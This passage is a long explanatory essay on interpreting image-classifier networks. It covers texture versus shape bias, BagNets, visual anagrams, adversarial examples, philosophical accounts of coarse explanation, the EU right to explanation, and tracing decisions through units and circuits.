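Many researchers had expected networks to favour shape over texture. The familiar sequence of labels, from edges to parts to objects, suggests that a network recognizes a car by assembling its outline from wheels and windows. Even if all those labels are accurate, we can't tell from them which answer the network will give when an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, because that depends on the weights.

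Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for finding the right category. This network's answer matched the shape 81 percent of the time. But the new training could have changed the units as well as the weights that connect them to the answers.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept all the units of an ordinary ResNet-50 and retrained only its last layer on the repainted photographs. The share of shape choices rose from 21 to 34 percent, still well below 81 percent, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76 to 65 percent. The old and new networks have identical activations on every image up to the last layer, so they differ in the same way as networks A and B. The weights in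 the last layer therefore explain part of the preference for texture, and the units below it probably explain much of the rest.

The effect was much larger on Waterbirds, a set of artificial images that show land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95 percent of the training images. A network trained on them was right 98 percent of the time on average, but only 75 percent on its worst combination of bird and background. Retraining the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of each combination raised the worst result to 93 percent and lowered the average to 94. The network already had units that could identify the bird, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background, and correct labels for every unit would not have revealed that.

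### Do networks really rely on texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the experiment with conflicting cues was unfair. The texture pictures also contained colour and pieces of outline. Style transfer spread the texture over the background, so texture covered more of the image than shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

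Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. Cutting a photograph into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts local shape, while a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges reduces texture. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its original accuracy after smoothing, but only 28 percent after shuffling. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

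However, the two treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so the comparison may exaggerate how much more the network relies on shape than on texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither treatment removes its target completely and that shuffling adds block-like artifacts.

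The two experiments also measure different things, and one network can produce both results. Suppose network B has a third unit that responds to cat fur and adds twice its activation to the cat score. An ordinary cat, with an outline activation of 2 and a fur activation of 3, gives a cat score of 8 and an elephant score of 0. Smoothing away the fur still leaves "cat" ahead by 2 to 0, so texture seems unnecessary. Replacing the fur with elephant skin puts "elephant" ahead by 6 to 2, so texture seems to outweigh shape. "Relies on texture" is itself a coarse explanation of a whole network, and it doesn't predict both results without knowledge of the weights.

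Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the usual score does not show how well a network recognizes either cue. A network that gets 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80 and 20 percent right. They made separate pictures of shapes and textures that people could recognize easily, and measured how high the network ranked the right category among all its answers. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50 scored 0.49 for texture, compared with 0.77 on the older test. But shape and texture never conflict in these pictures, and the researchers chose categories in which one cue was especially distinctive. The result shows that ResNet-50 can use both cues about equally well in suitable pictures, but it does not show which cue the network follows when they conflict.

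### Newer networks

Burgert and colleagues ran their test on people and twelve networks. The table gives some of the results as percentages of each one's accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 24.0 | 89.2 |
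| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional design) | 64.7 | 92.5 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| Swin (vision transformer) | 71.3 | 90.6 |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 75.8 | 94.9 |

Better training more than doubled ResNet-50's result on images with disrupted shape, bringing it to about the level of the standard vision transformer. So the type of network does not determine which cues it needs. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, since modern training often uses images with pieces cut out, which somewhat resemble the shuffled photographs. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

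Kim and colleagues also found a preference for shape in all six large vision transformers they tested. Three were open versions of CLIP and three were versions of DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Two of the three CLIP models had shown no significant preference on the older test with conflicting cues.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, show even more clearly that one set of activations can lead to different decisions. An encoder such as CLIP's usually processes the image, and a language model then combines the result with the question. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave such models the images with conflicting cues. Most chose the shape between 53 and 74 percent of the time.

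Changing only the wording of the question raised InternVL-Chat 1.1's score from 49 to 72 percent. The image encoder receives the image but not the question, so its units had the same activations for both wordings. Even perfect labels for those units could not explain why the answer changed. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the argument applies to any model whose image encoder doesn't receive the question.

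Gavrikov and colleagues also measured the confidence of three of the models in each possible answer. Nearly all of the confidence was in the answer matching one cue, and the answer matching the other cue usually didn't rank second. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most likely answers included both cues in only 18 percent of cases. Yet the encoder must have passed on information about both cues, since the wording of the question could change which cue the model's answer matched.

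### When the arrangement matters

Some networks combine evidence so simply that interactions between distant parts of an image don't affect the result. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced a family of these networks, called BagNets. A BagNet splits an image into small overlapping patches, scores each patch for every category, and averages the scores regardless of where the patches are. An image of five unconnected wheels would therefore provide more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

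A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about a seventh of the image's width, had the right category among its five highest scores for 87.6 percent of ImageNet photographs. A BagNet using patches of 17 by 17 pixels matched AlexNet.

Because the final score is an average, each patch's contribution can be calculated exactly. This sometimes reveals a surprising reason for a correct answer. BagNets often recognized the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to photograph a tench while holding it as a trophy. A deep network still scores each patch, so the explanation is exact only for how the patch scores combine.

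Covering parts of an image can test whether an ordinary network has the same simplicity. If two parts don't interact, covering both should change a class score by the sum of the changes from covering each alone. In the version of network A with the combining unit, covering the outline lowers the elephant score by 4 and covering the skin lowers it by 7. Covering both lowers it by 7 rather than 11, so the two parts interact.

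Brendel and Bethge made this comparison by covering squares that together made up a quarter of each image, first one at a time and then all at once. VGG-16 had few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks had more. Scrambling the images into textures lowered VGG-16's accuracy only from 90 to 79 percent. A list of local features may therefore explain much of how VGG-16 makes its decisions, but less of how later networks do.

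*Visual anagrams* test what a list of local features leaves out. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network passes only if it recognizes both pictures, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

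BagNets scored near chance. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs recognized both pictures in 24 percent of pairs, while one of the same size trained on captioned images with the SigLIP method did so in 78 percent. The two transformers had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, at 76 and 75 percent. Labels that described only what each piece contained would be identical for both pictures in a pair, so they could not explain why the answer changed from "wolf" to "elephant".

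To find out how a network uses the arrangement, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could exchange information in DINOv2. The score on the anagrams fell sharply when each patch in a middle layer could use only its close neighbours, but hardly changed when each could use only distant patches. So this network recognizes the arrangement through long-range interactions in its middle layers. Training on repainted photographs, which makes networks choose shape more often when cues conflict, improved the anagram score little or not at all. Two "shape-based" networks can therefore differ in whether they can use the arrangement of an object's parts.

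### Many small contributions

A natural way to shorten an explanation is to mention only the units with the largest weights. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) tested how much this loses in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. The last layer of their ResNet-50 computes each class score from 2,048 units. They first kept only the ten units with the largest weights for each class, then instead removed those ten and kept the rest.

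| Task | All units | Only the largest weights | All the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (10 largest per category) | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Positive or negative film reviews (5 largest) | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |

On ImageNet, the units that a short explanation would leave out were almost as accurate by themselves as the ones it would include. In the second task, a version of BERT judged sentences from film reviews. Its five main units alone did little better than guessing, and removing them made almost no difference. An explanation that named only those five would therefore have been very misleading, even if it labelled each one correctly.

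These are averages over many inputs, so they don't show how often small contributions reverse a particular decision. Results from BagNets suggest that this may be common. Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch's score with 1 if it passed a threshold and 0 if it didn't, and for some thresholds accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Counting the patches that passed the threshold therefore worked nearly as well as using their exact scores, as one would expect if many weak pieces of evidence usually decide the answer.

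### Changes that people cannot see

An *adversarial example* is an image altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. People usually notice no difference. For example, Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort until their network answered "bedroom".

A little arithmetic shows how a tiny change can have a large effect. Suppose the outline unit depends on 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.03 or −0.03. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an attacker changes each one by 0.004, about one step on the scale of 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. If the attacker raises the pixels with negative weights and lowers the others, the activation falls by

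$$10{,}000\times 0.03\times 0.004=1.2$$

This takes the outline activation from 2 to 0.8, and network A changes its answer from "cat" to "elephant". Someone with only the picture and the label "cat outline" would have no reason to expect this, since the outline looks the same as before. Someone who could read the activations would see the drop but could not have predicted it from the label. Similarly, the units for snow and mountains in the ski-resort case became less active although the snow and mountains were still plainly visible.

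Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many such changes exploit patterns that really do help to classify photographs. For a task with two answers, written as $y=1$ and $y=-1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if on average it points to the right answer, and *robust* if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

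$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\bigl[y\,f(x)\bigr]>0\qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]>0$$

A feature that is useful but not robust might average 0.5 in the right direction on ordinary photographs and −0.7 after an attack.

To test whether networks use such features, they altered each training photograph slightly until a network assigned it to a new category, then relabelled it with that category. The collection seemed full of mistakes to a person, such as clear pictures of dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

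| Training collection | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new category | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new category for all images of a kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every altered dog is labelled "cat", a network that learned from what people can see would call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing is right 10 percent of the time, the new network was right 44 percent of the time. It must have learned from patterns that people overlook but that also occur in normal photographs of the right category. Gabriel Goh found that visible features may account for a little of the accuracy when the categories are random, but they can't explain the result in the last row.

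Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the network computes. This may be too pessimistic. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the patterns are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, "dog nose" could be a reasonable label for a unit, and the problem would be that faint traces of a nose also activate it.

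Other researchers question how far the explanation extends. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the patterns are useful in general, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use predictive patterns from attacks that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Labels for what the network has learned about photographs would help even less with a blind spot, because no property of ordinary photographs corresponds to it.

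### Would more detailed labels be enough?

One could object that the labels fail only because they are too few and too vague. With a precise label for every unit and all the activations for the image, a patient reader might be able to work out the decision.

This is nearly right for the last layer of an image classifier, where each class score is a weighted sum. If $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $b$ stands for the constant that the layer adds to each score, the lead of "cat" over "elephant" is

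$$s_{\text{cat}}-s_{\text{eleph}}=\sum_i\,(w_{\text{cat},i}-w_{\text{eleph},i})\,a_i+(b_{\text{cat}}-b_{\text{eleph}})$$

In network A, the outline unit puts "cat" ahead by 6 and the skin unit reduces that lead by 3, which fully explains this step. The formula also shows that a very active unit can be irrelevant. A fur unit that added equally to both scores would not help explain the network's choice between them.

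But the calculation requires the weights, so a reader who had only labels and activations still could not tell network A from network B. Adding the weight to each label, as in "cat outline, adds three times its activation to the cat score", would let the reader tell them apart, but the explanation would then no longer consist only of labels.

Even with the weights, a sum over 2,048 units is too long to follow. Wong and colleagues shortened it by refitting the last layer with a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty set most weights to exactly zero, so each ImageNet category used only about 20 units. Accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.2 percent. With only the ten largest weights per category, the refitted layer still reached 69.8 percent.

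They then tested whether people could use this information. Participants saw pictures describing five of the units the layer used for a category, and the units' weights, but not the category's name. They had to pick which of three photographs the network would rate highest for that category. Participants were right 63 percent of the time with the refitted layer and 36 percent with the original. Guessing would give 33 percent. A forum post, *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks*, recommends this kind of test for explanations in general.

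So descriptions of units help people predict decisions if there are few units, a simple sum combines them, and the weights are given with the descriptions. Even with only five units, the participants were still wrong in more than a third of cases. The refitted layer also belongs to a new network, which uses the same units as the original but may make its decisions for different reasons.

The sum can also be informative without refitting if the parts of an image hardly interact. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the class scores for Waterbirds were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so one could say with some confidence how much each contributed to a particular mistake.

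The reply works much less well for the layers before the last. The formula starts from an outline activation of 2, but a full account of the decision would also explain why the activation was 2 and not 0.8. That depends on earlier units, their weights and the rectifiers between them. In a network that recognizes visual anagrams, "elephant shape" might be an accurate label for a late unit, but it would not explain how the network recognized an elephant in pieces that can also be arranged into a wolf.

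More precise labels don't remove this difficulty. To predict that a unit's activation will be 2 for one image and 0.8 for another that looks identical, a label would have to specify how the unit responds to each of thousands of pixels, and nobody could express that in a few everyday words.

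## When is a coarse explanation good enough?

Like a label on a layer or unit, "the heart pumps blood" is a coarse explanation. It leaves out the individual muscle cells, but most questions about circulation can be answered without them. Philosophers have argued for decades about when such explanations are adequate, and several have recently applied the arguments to neural networks. Some defend leaving out the detail, while others think labels are incomplete until it is filled in. The case for leaving it out is much stronger when explaining a network's general behaviour than when explaining a single decision.

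### Explaining an ability by simpler abilities

*Functional analysis* explains what a system can do in terms of the simpler things its parts can do and how those parts are organized. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, credits the idea to the philosopher Robert Cummins. On an assembly line, for example, each station performs one easy task, and the line can produce a car because the stations perform their tasks in the right order.

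Someone might explain in this way how a network recognizes dogs, by listing units that detect heads, fur and legs. How much this explains depends partly on how much simpler each unit's task is than recognizing a dog. Detecting a dog's head is nearly as hard, so the label mostly moves the problem to an earlier layer. Computing a difference in brightness is far simpler, but then nearly all of the explanation has to come from how thousands of such units work together, which the labels don't describe. A list of labels is therefore less than a functional analysis, like a list of stations without the order in which the car passes through them. The two networks that had the same labelled units but gave opposite answers differed only in their organization.

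A part's function also depends on the ability being explained. The heart makes a thumping noise as reliably as it pumps, but only the pumping helps to explain circulation. Similarly, a unit that responds to fur may still help to explain how a network distinguishes animals from cars, even if it has no function in distinguishing two furry animals.

### Mechanism sketches

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that a functional analysis is a *mechanism sketch*. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organized activities produce the thing to be explained. A sketch omits some of the mechanism's structure, and filling in what is missing turns it into a full mechanistic explanation. On this view, the label "detects dog heads" is acceptable as a first draft of an explanation.

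Piccinini and Craver wrote about psychology and neuroscience, and Rabiza (2026) applies the idea to neural networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). By the strictest standard, a complete explanation specifies every causally relevant part and operation. Explanations of networks seem to fail this standard because they describe the mathematics and leave out the chips that perform it. Rabiza replies that they can remain sketches in this respect, since the physical details seldom matter for evaluating or improving the network.

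An explanation of a network can reasonably leave out the hardware, because the network gives the same scores on any working chip, apart from small rounding differences. Different weights can give different answers, so leaving out the weights needs a separate justification.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, find a gap of this second kind in much research on networks. Many studies stop once they have located a component that affects the output, without specifying what operation it performs. Vilas and colleagues want a complete explanation to cover three things:

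- what the system computes, and why
- the steps by which it computes this
- the components that carry out each step, and how they interact

Stopping at a coarse explanation can cause practical problems. Researchers had located layers of a language model that carried factual information, but later work found that this did not make those layers an effective place to edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the layers' role had been misdescribed because nobody had spelled out, step by step, how the model produced its answer.

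The best argument for accepting sketches is that adding detail can make an explanation less general. Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, points out that scientists value both generality and precision in models but often cannot have both. If supporters of mechanistic explanation accept generality as a goal, they have no reason to call every sketch unsatisfactory. If they reject it, functional analysis has a different goal from mechanistic explanation and isn't an incomplete version of it. For example, "many first-layer filters have stripes at some angle" is true of both AlexNet and InceptionV1. Adding the exact weights of AlexNet's filters would make the statement more precise, but it would then be true only of AlexNet.

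Rumana accepts this defence for general kinds of behaviour but not for single events. Rumana writes about the behaviour of organisms, but the argument also applies to networks. If someone wants to know why one network misread one photograph, it helps them little that a statement is also true of other networks.

An explanation of a single event can be short if it answers a narrow question. A full explanation of Socrates' death would list everything that made a difference to it, but mentioning the poison is almost enough to explain why he died rather than lived. Similarly, an account of a network's decision explains why it made that decision rather than another, so it need not mention everything the network computed.

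This helps more in some cases than in others. The drop in the outline activation is enough to explain why network A gave different answers to two images that looked alike. But in the version with fifty small units, it took at least 31 of them to put "elephant" ahead, so any answer to "why elephant rather than cat?" has to mention them, even if only as a group. *Beate Krickel and Matej Kohár on the Completeness of Mechanistic Explanation*, a summary of their work, lists as an open problem how to tell which details are relevant to a particular contrast.

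More detail does not always make an explanation better. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that even a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless on its own for explaining the model's behaviour in a specific context. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these levels is more real than the others. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which depends on the researcher's goals.

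### Which question does a label answer?

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three things one can know about a program. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the general rules it uses to turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened in one run, with the actual data and hardware.

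A person can have any one of these without the others. For example, cosmologists knew what calculation two standard software packages were supposed to perform, but they found errors in the code only when they compared the packages' results. Studying an algorithm or its code would not reveal that a cosmic ray had corrupted the data from a telescope on a balloon.

The table applies the distinction to a label.

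| Question | Creel's term | What "this unit detects dog heads" contributes |
|---|---|---|
| By what rules does the network turn photographs into answers? | Functional transparency | One kind of evidence the rules may use, but not how they use it |
| How do its units and weights carry out those rules? | Structural transparency | A description of one part, without its connections |
| What happened when it processed this photograph? | Run transparency | Nothing, until someone adds the unit's activation on this photograph |

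A label therefore mainly answers a small part of the structural question. Creel doubts that even a full map of this kind would be enough for a deep network, because its units are so simple and numerous. Rabiza replies that a map of larger parts, such as circuits or the entries of a learned dictionary, is better. As evidence, Rabiza cites researchers who worked out how InceptionV1 detects curves and then set the weights of a blank network by hand so that it detected them the same way. But Rabiza concedes that a better map does not necessarily reveal the overall algorithm or what happened on a particular run.

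Creel also warns against confusing explaining a single prediction with explaining a whole model. A program may have one path that is easy to follow, such as one that leads straight to an error message, while the rest remains obscure. With labels, people more often make the reverse mistake of assuming that knowing roughly what a network's units do lets them explain any of its answers.

### Simplifications that are false but useful

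Scientists often explain things with *idealized* models, which they know to be false in some respects. The simplest model of a gas assumes that molecules have no size and don't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but the model correctly explains why squeezing a gas into half the space roughly doubles its pressure.

Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), defends methods that explain one system by means of a simpler one. A well-known example is LIME, introduced by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin in 2016, which examines how a classifier's output changes around one input and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Critics object that the weighted sum works quite differently from the classifier, so it can only rationalize the classifier's answer. Fleisher replies that idealized models also work differently from what they represent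 and can still provide genuine understanding.

The version of network A with a combining unit shows both the strength and the limit of this reply. Its elephant score for the cat with elephant skin was 3 + 4 × max(0, 2 + 3 − 4) = 7, where 3 is the skin activation and 2 is the outline activation. Near this image, the score rises by 5 for each unit of skin activation, so a weighted sum matches the network exactly. But if the skin activation drops to 1, the combining unit switches off, and the network's score is 1 while the weighted sum predicts −3.

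An idealized explanation can account for a single decision as well as general behaviour, but only if the details it omits make no difference in that case. Physicists know when they can ignore the attraction between gas molecules, and that they can't when the gas is about to turn into a liquid. There is seldom a comparable rule for neural networks, so anyone who explains a network's decision about an image by one labelled unit has to check that the unlabelled units didn't determine the result for that image.

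Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) defends coarse explanations differently, arguing that how much we can learn from a model depends less on its complexity than on how much evidence connects it to the thing it is about. A doctor could learn from an accurate network that a mole's appearance is a good guide to whether it is cancerous, without knowing what any unit does, provided that other research supports the connection. The argument is convincing about what we can learn about the world from a network, but it does not help a patient who asks why the network classified one particular mole as harmless.

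### Understanding the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest that the search for a short description of a trained network may be hopeless. Students understand the code that defines a network that learns to recognize objects, which can be fewer than a hundred lines. But the trained network has millions of weights, and they admit they cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog.

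Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go, where any short set of rules leaves out many others that would still improve play noticeably. Recognizing objects may be more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Balloons, for instance, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that uses such facts has to store them. They report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not make sense of even those compressed versions.

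They also reject the comparison with a gas, at least for brains performing complicated tasks. A few quantities such as temperature can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each brain cell, however, may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The units of a trained network, each with its own learned weights, seem more like brain cells than atoms.

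Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people currently understand a network best through its architecture, the objective it was trained on and the rule that adjusted its weights. These are short enough to write down, and although the training data are too long for that, one can say where they came from. Such knowledge explains a good deal about a network's general behaviour. For example, networks trained on Waterbirds rely on backgrounds because the background nearly always matched the bird during training.

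A description of how a network was trained explains much less about a single decision. Two networks can share an architecture, an objective, a learning rule and a dataset, and still classify the same photograph of a bird differently because they started from different random weights. Knowing how they were trained would not tell us which network is correct, or why.

The compression argument concerns descriptions that would work for every input, so it does not rule out short explanations of single decisions, which may depend on only a small part of what a network has learned. Lillicrap and Kording allow that a meaningful description of trained networks may eventually be found. Their suggested test for one is demanding, because people would have to be able to use it to write a powerful network directly, without training. The hand-built curve detectors passed a test of this kind for one small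 part of a network.

### Teaching, comparing networks and finding faults

For an introductory lesson, "from edges to textures to parts to objects" is probably good enough. It describes the general trend correctly, and the exceptions matter little to beginners. The main risk is that students will draw conclusions the sequence doesn't support, such as that networks recognize objects by their outlines. A teacher can prevent this by adding that the labels describe what many units respond to, not how much each feature affects the network's output.

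Coarse labels can also be good enough for comparing architectures, because errors in individual labels matter less in a count over hundreds of units. Network Dissection's cut-off, for instance, was too low for judging single units but good enough for ranking whole networks. The comparison is fair only if the labelling method makes similar mistakes for each network. A list of concepts that suits one network better than another would bias the result.

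A *spurious cue* is a pattern that happens to go with the right answer in the training images. Finding one takes more care, but a label can provide the first clue. If a unit that supports the answer "tench" responds to fingers, a researcher can edit the hands out of photographs of the fish and see whether the network's answer changes. The label doesn't have to be precise, because the experiment supplies the evidence.

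A single unit may be enough to reveal a spurious cue, but showing that a network has none is much harder, because it requires checking everything that could carry one, including units with vague labels and unlabelled combinations of units. A list of sensible labels is therefore poor evidence that a network is safe to use.

### Answering a person affected by a decision

People who are refused a loan or a contract usually want to know about their own case. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi distinguished two kinds of explanation. An explanation of *system functionality* covers the general logic of an automated system, such as the categories it uses and the kinds of consequences it has. An explanation of a *specific decision* covers the reasons for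 one result, such as how the system weighed a particular person's data. Only the first can be given before the decision is made. Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's data protection law guaranteed at most an explanation of system functionality.

The EU Court of Justice went further in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances inadequate. The law entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's personal data to reach that result.

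The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. A complex formula, or a detailed description of every step of the calculation, would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit the information to the responsible authority or court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see.

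A general label would fail this test. "The system uses payment history" may be true of every applicant, and it leaves out how the system used this applicant's history. Suppose a lender requires a score of 50 and an applicant gets 46. Each year at the same address adds 2 points, and paying off an overdue bill would add 5. "You would have passed with two more years at your address" and "you would have passed if you had paid the bill" are both short, specific and true, but the second is more useful because the applicant can act on it.

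The lender can find both answers by changing the data and running the system again, without labelling any units. This is harder with photographs, because the smallest change that alters an image classifier's output is often invisible to people. A useful explanation must use changes people can recognize, such as replacing elephant skin with fur, and labels can at least suggest which to try.

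## How far can a single decision be traced through the units?

The longest possible account of a decision lists every step of the arithmetic. InceptionV1 performs about 1.5 billion multiplications on one photograph, so a person reading one per second would need more than 47 years. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a list the *straightforward explanation*. It exists for every network and input and formally proves that the input leads to the output, but they do not consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A label is easy to read but does not determine the answer. Researchers who trace decisions look for something between the two, and have had the most success with the last layer, a few small circuits, and some answers from language models.

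### Splitting a score into contributions

The last layer is the easiest step to shorten, because the lead of one class over another is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. InceptionV1 averages each of its last 1,024 activation maps over 49 positions before it applies the weights, so a researcher can split the lead by position as well as by unit:

$$s_A-s_B=\frac{1}{49}\sum_i\sum_p\,(w_{A,i}-w_{B,i})\,a_{i,p}+(b_A-b_B)$$

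Here $a_{i,p}$ is the activation of unit $i$ at position $p$. These 50,176 contributions and the constant add up exactly to the lead. Summing the contributions by unit shows which labelled units favoured the winner. Summing them by position shows only roughly where the evidence was, because each position in a late layer draws on a large part of the photograph.

The same arithmetic works one layer further back, because a unit's total before the rectifier is also a weighted sum. In network A from the earlier example, the cat-outline unit had an activation of 2 and added 6 to the cat score, so its weight was 3. Suppose a pointed-ear unit contributed 3 to the outline unit's total and a smooth-curve unit contributed −1. Multiplying each contribution by the outline unit's weight gives 9 for the ear unit and −3 for the curve unit, which add up to 6.

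These figures do not predict how the cat score would change if a unit were removed. Removing the ear unit would leave the outline unit with a total of −1, which the rectifier turns into 0, so the cat score would fall by 6 rather than 9. An account of a decision may need both contributions, which divide up the score the network gave this photograph, and ablations, which compare that score with the one it would give without a particular unit.

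### Following one labelled unit back to the pixels

Following every path through a deep network separately is impossible. With 100 active units in each of ten layers, there are already $10^{20}$ paths. *Layer-wise relevance propagation*, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, avoids this by passing totals back one layer at a time. If $R_j$ is the part of the class score that the method has assigned to unit $j$, an earlier unit $i$ receives

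$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$. In the cat example, the ear unit receives 3/2 of the outline unit's 6, which is 9 again.

The rule becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If the ear unit had contributed 30 and the curve unit −28, the outline unit would still have an activation of 2, but the shares would be 90 and −84. Researchers therefore modify the rule, for example by limiting the effect of negative contributions. Different rules give different shares for the same decision, so there is no single correct way to split a score beyond the last layer.

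Reduan Achtibat and colleagues (2023) applied this method to individual units in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their program passes the score back to a chosen layer, keeps one unit's share, sets the other shares in that layer to zero, and continues back to the pixels. The resulting heat map shows which part of the photograph supported the class through that unit. To help people label the unit, the program also finds the images in which it contributed most to a score, rather than those that activated it most.

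Ranking units by their contribution to the class score more directly addresses the problem in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car, where the most active unit responded to text but the classification depended on the wheel. The text unit would rank low if its activation added little to the score. This account still depends on a person labelling each unit correctly, and it does not explain why a unit responded to particular pixels.

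### What the weights between units add

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compares an unlabelled network with a computer program whose variables nobody understands. To reverse engineer the network, one has to work out what each unit represents and then understand the weights that connect the units. A *circuit* is a set of units and the weights between them that together compute something identifiable. The best-known examples are in InceptionV1.

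*Zoom In* describes a unit in one of the middle layers that detects cars by combining earlier units for windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights favour windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. Suppose a window unit and a wheel unit both have an activation of 1, and the car unit's weights for windows are 2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, with the reverse for wheels. An upright car produces a total of 2 + 2 = 4. The same car upside down produces −1 − 1 = −2, which the rectifier turns into 0. The labels "windows" and "wheels" are correct for both pictures, but only the weights explain why the car unit responds just to the upright car. Labels alone also left out the arrangement of the pieces in the visual anagrams, where changing it changed the answer.

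A second circuit described in *Zoom In* detects dog heads over four layers. For three of these layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored groups of units, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The groups inhibit each other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. Some units also detect whether the neck is on the correct side of the head. An explanation of the network's response to one photograph of a dog facing left can leave out part of the circuit, since the right-facing units are mostly inactive, but a general explanation has to include both groups.

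Neither circuit reaches a class score. InceptionV1 distinguishes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a circuit for dog heads does not explain why the network's output was "Pomeranian" rather than another breed. The researchers also mention more direct connections from parts of the head to the later units, so the circuit is only the main route, even for the head detectors.

### Reading and rewriting the curve detectors

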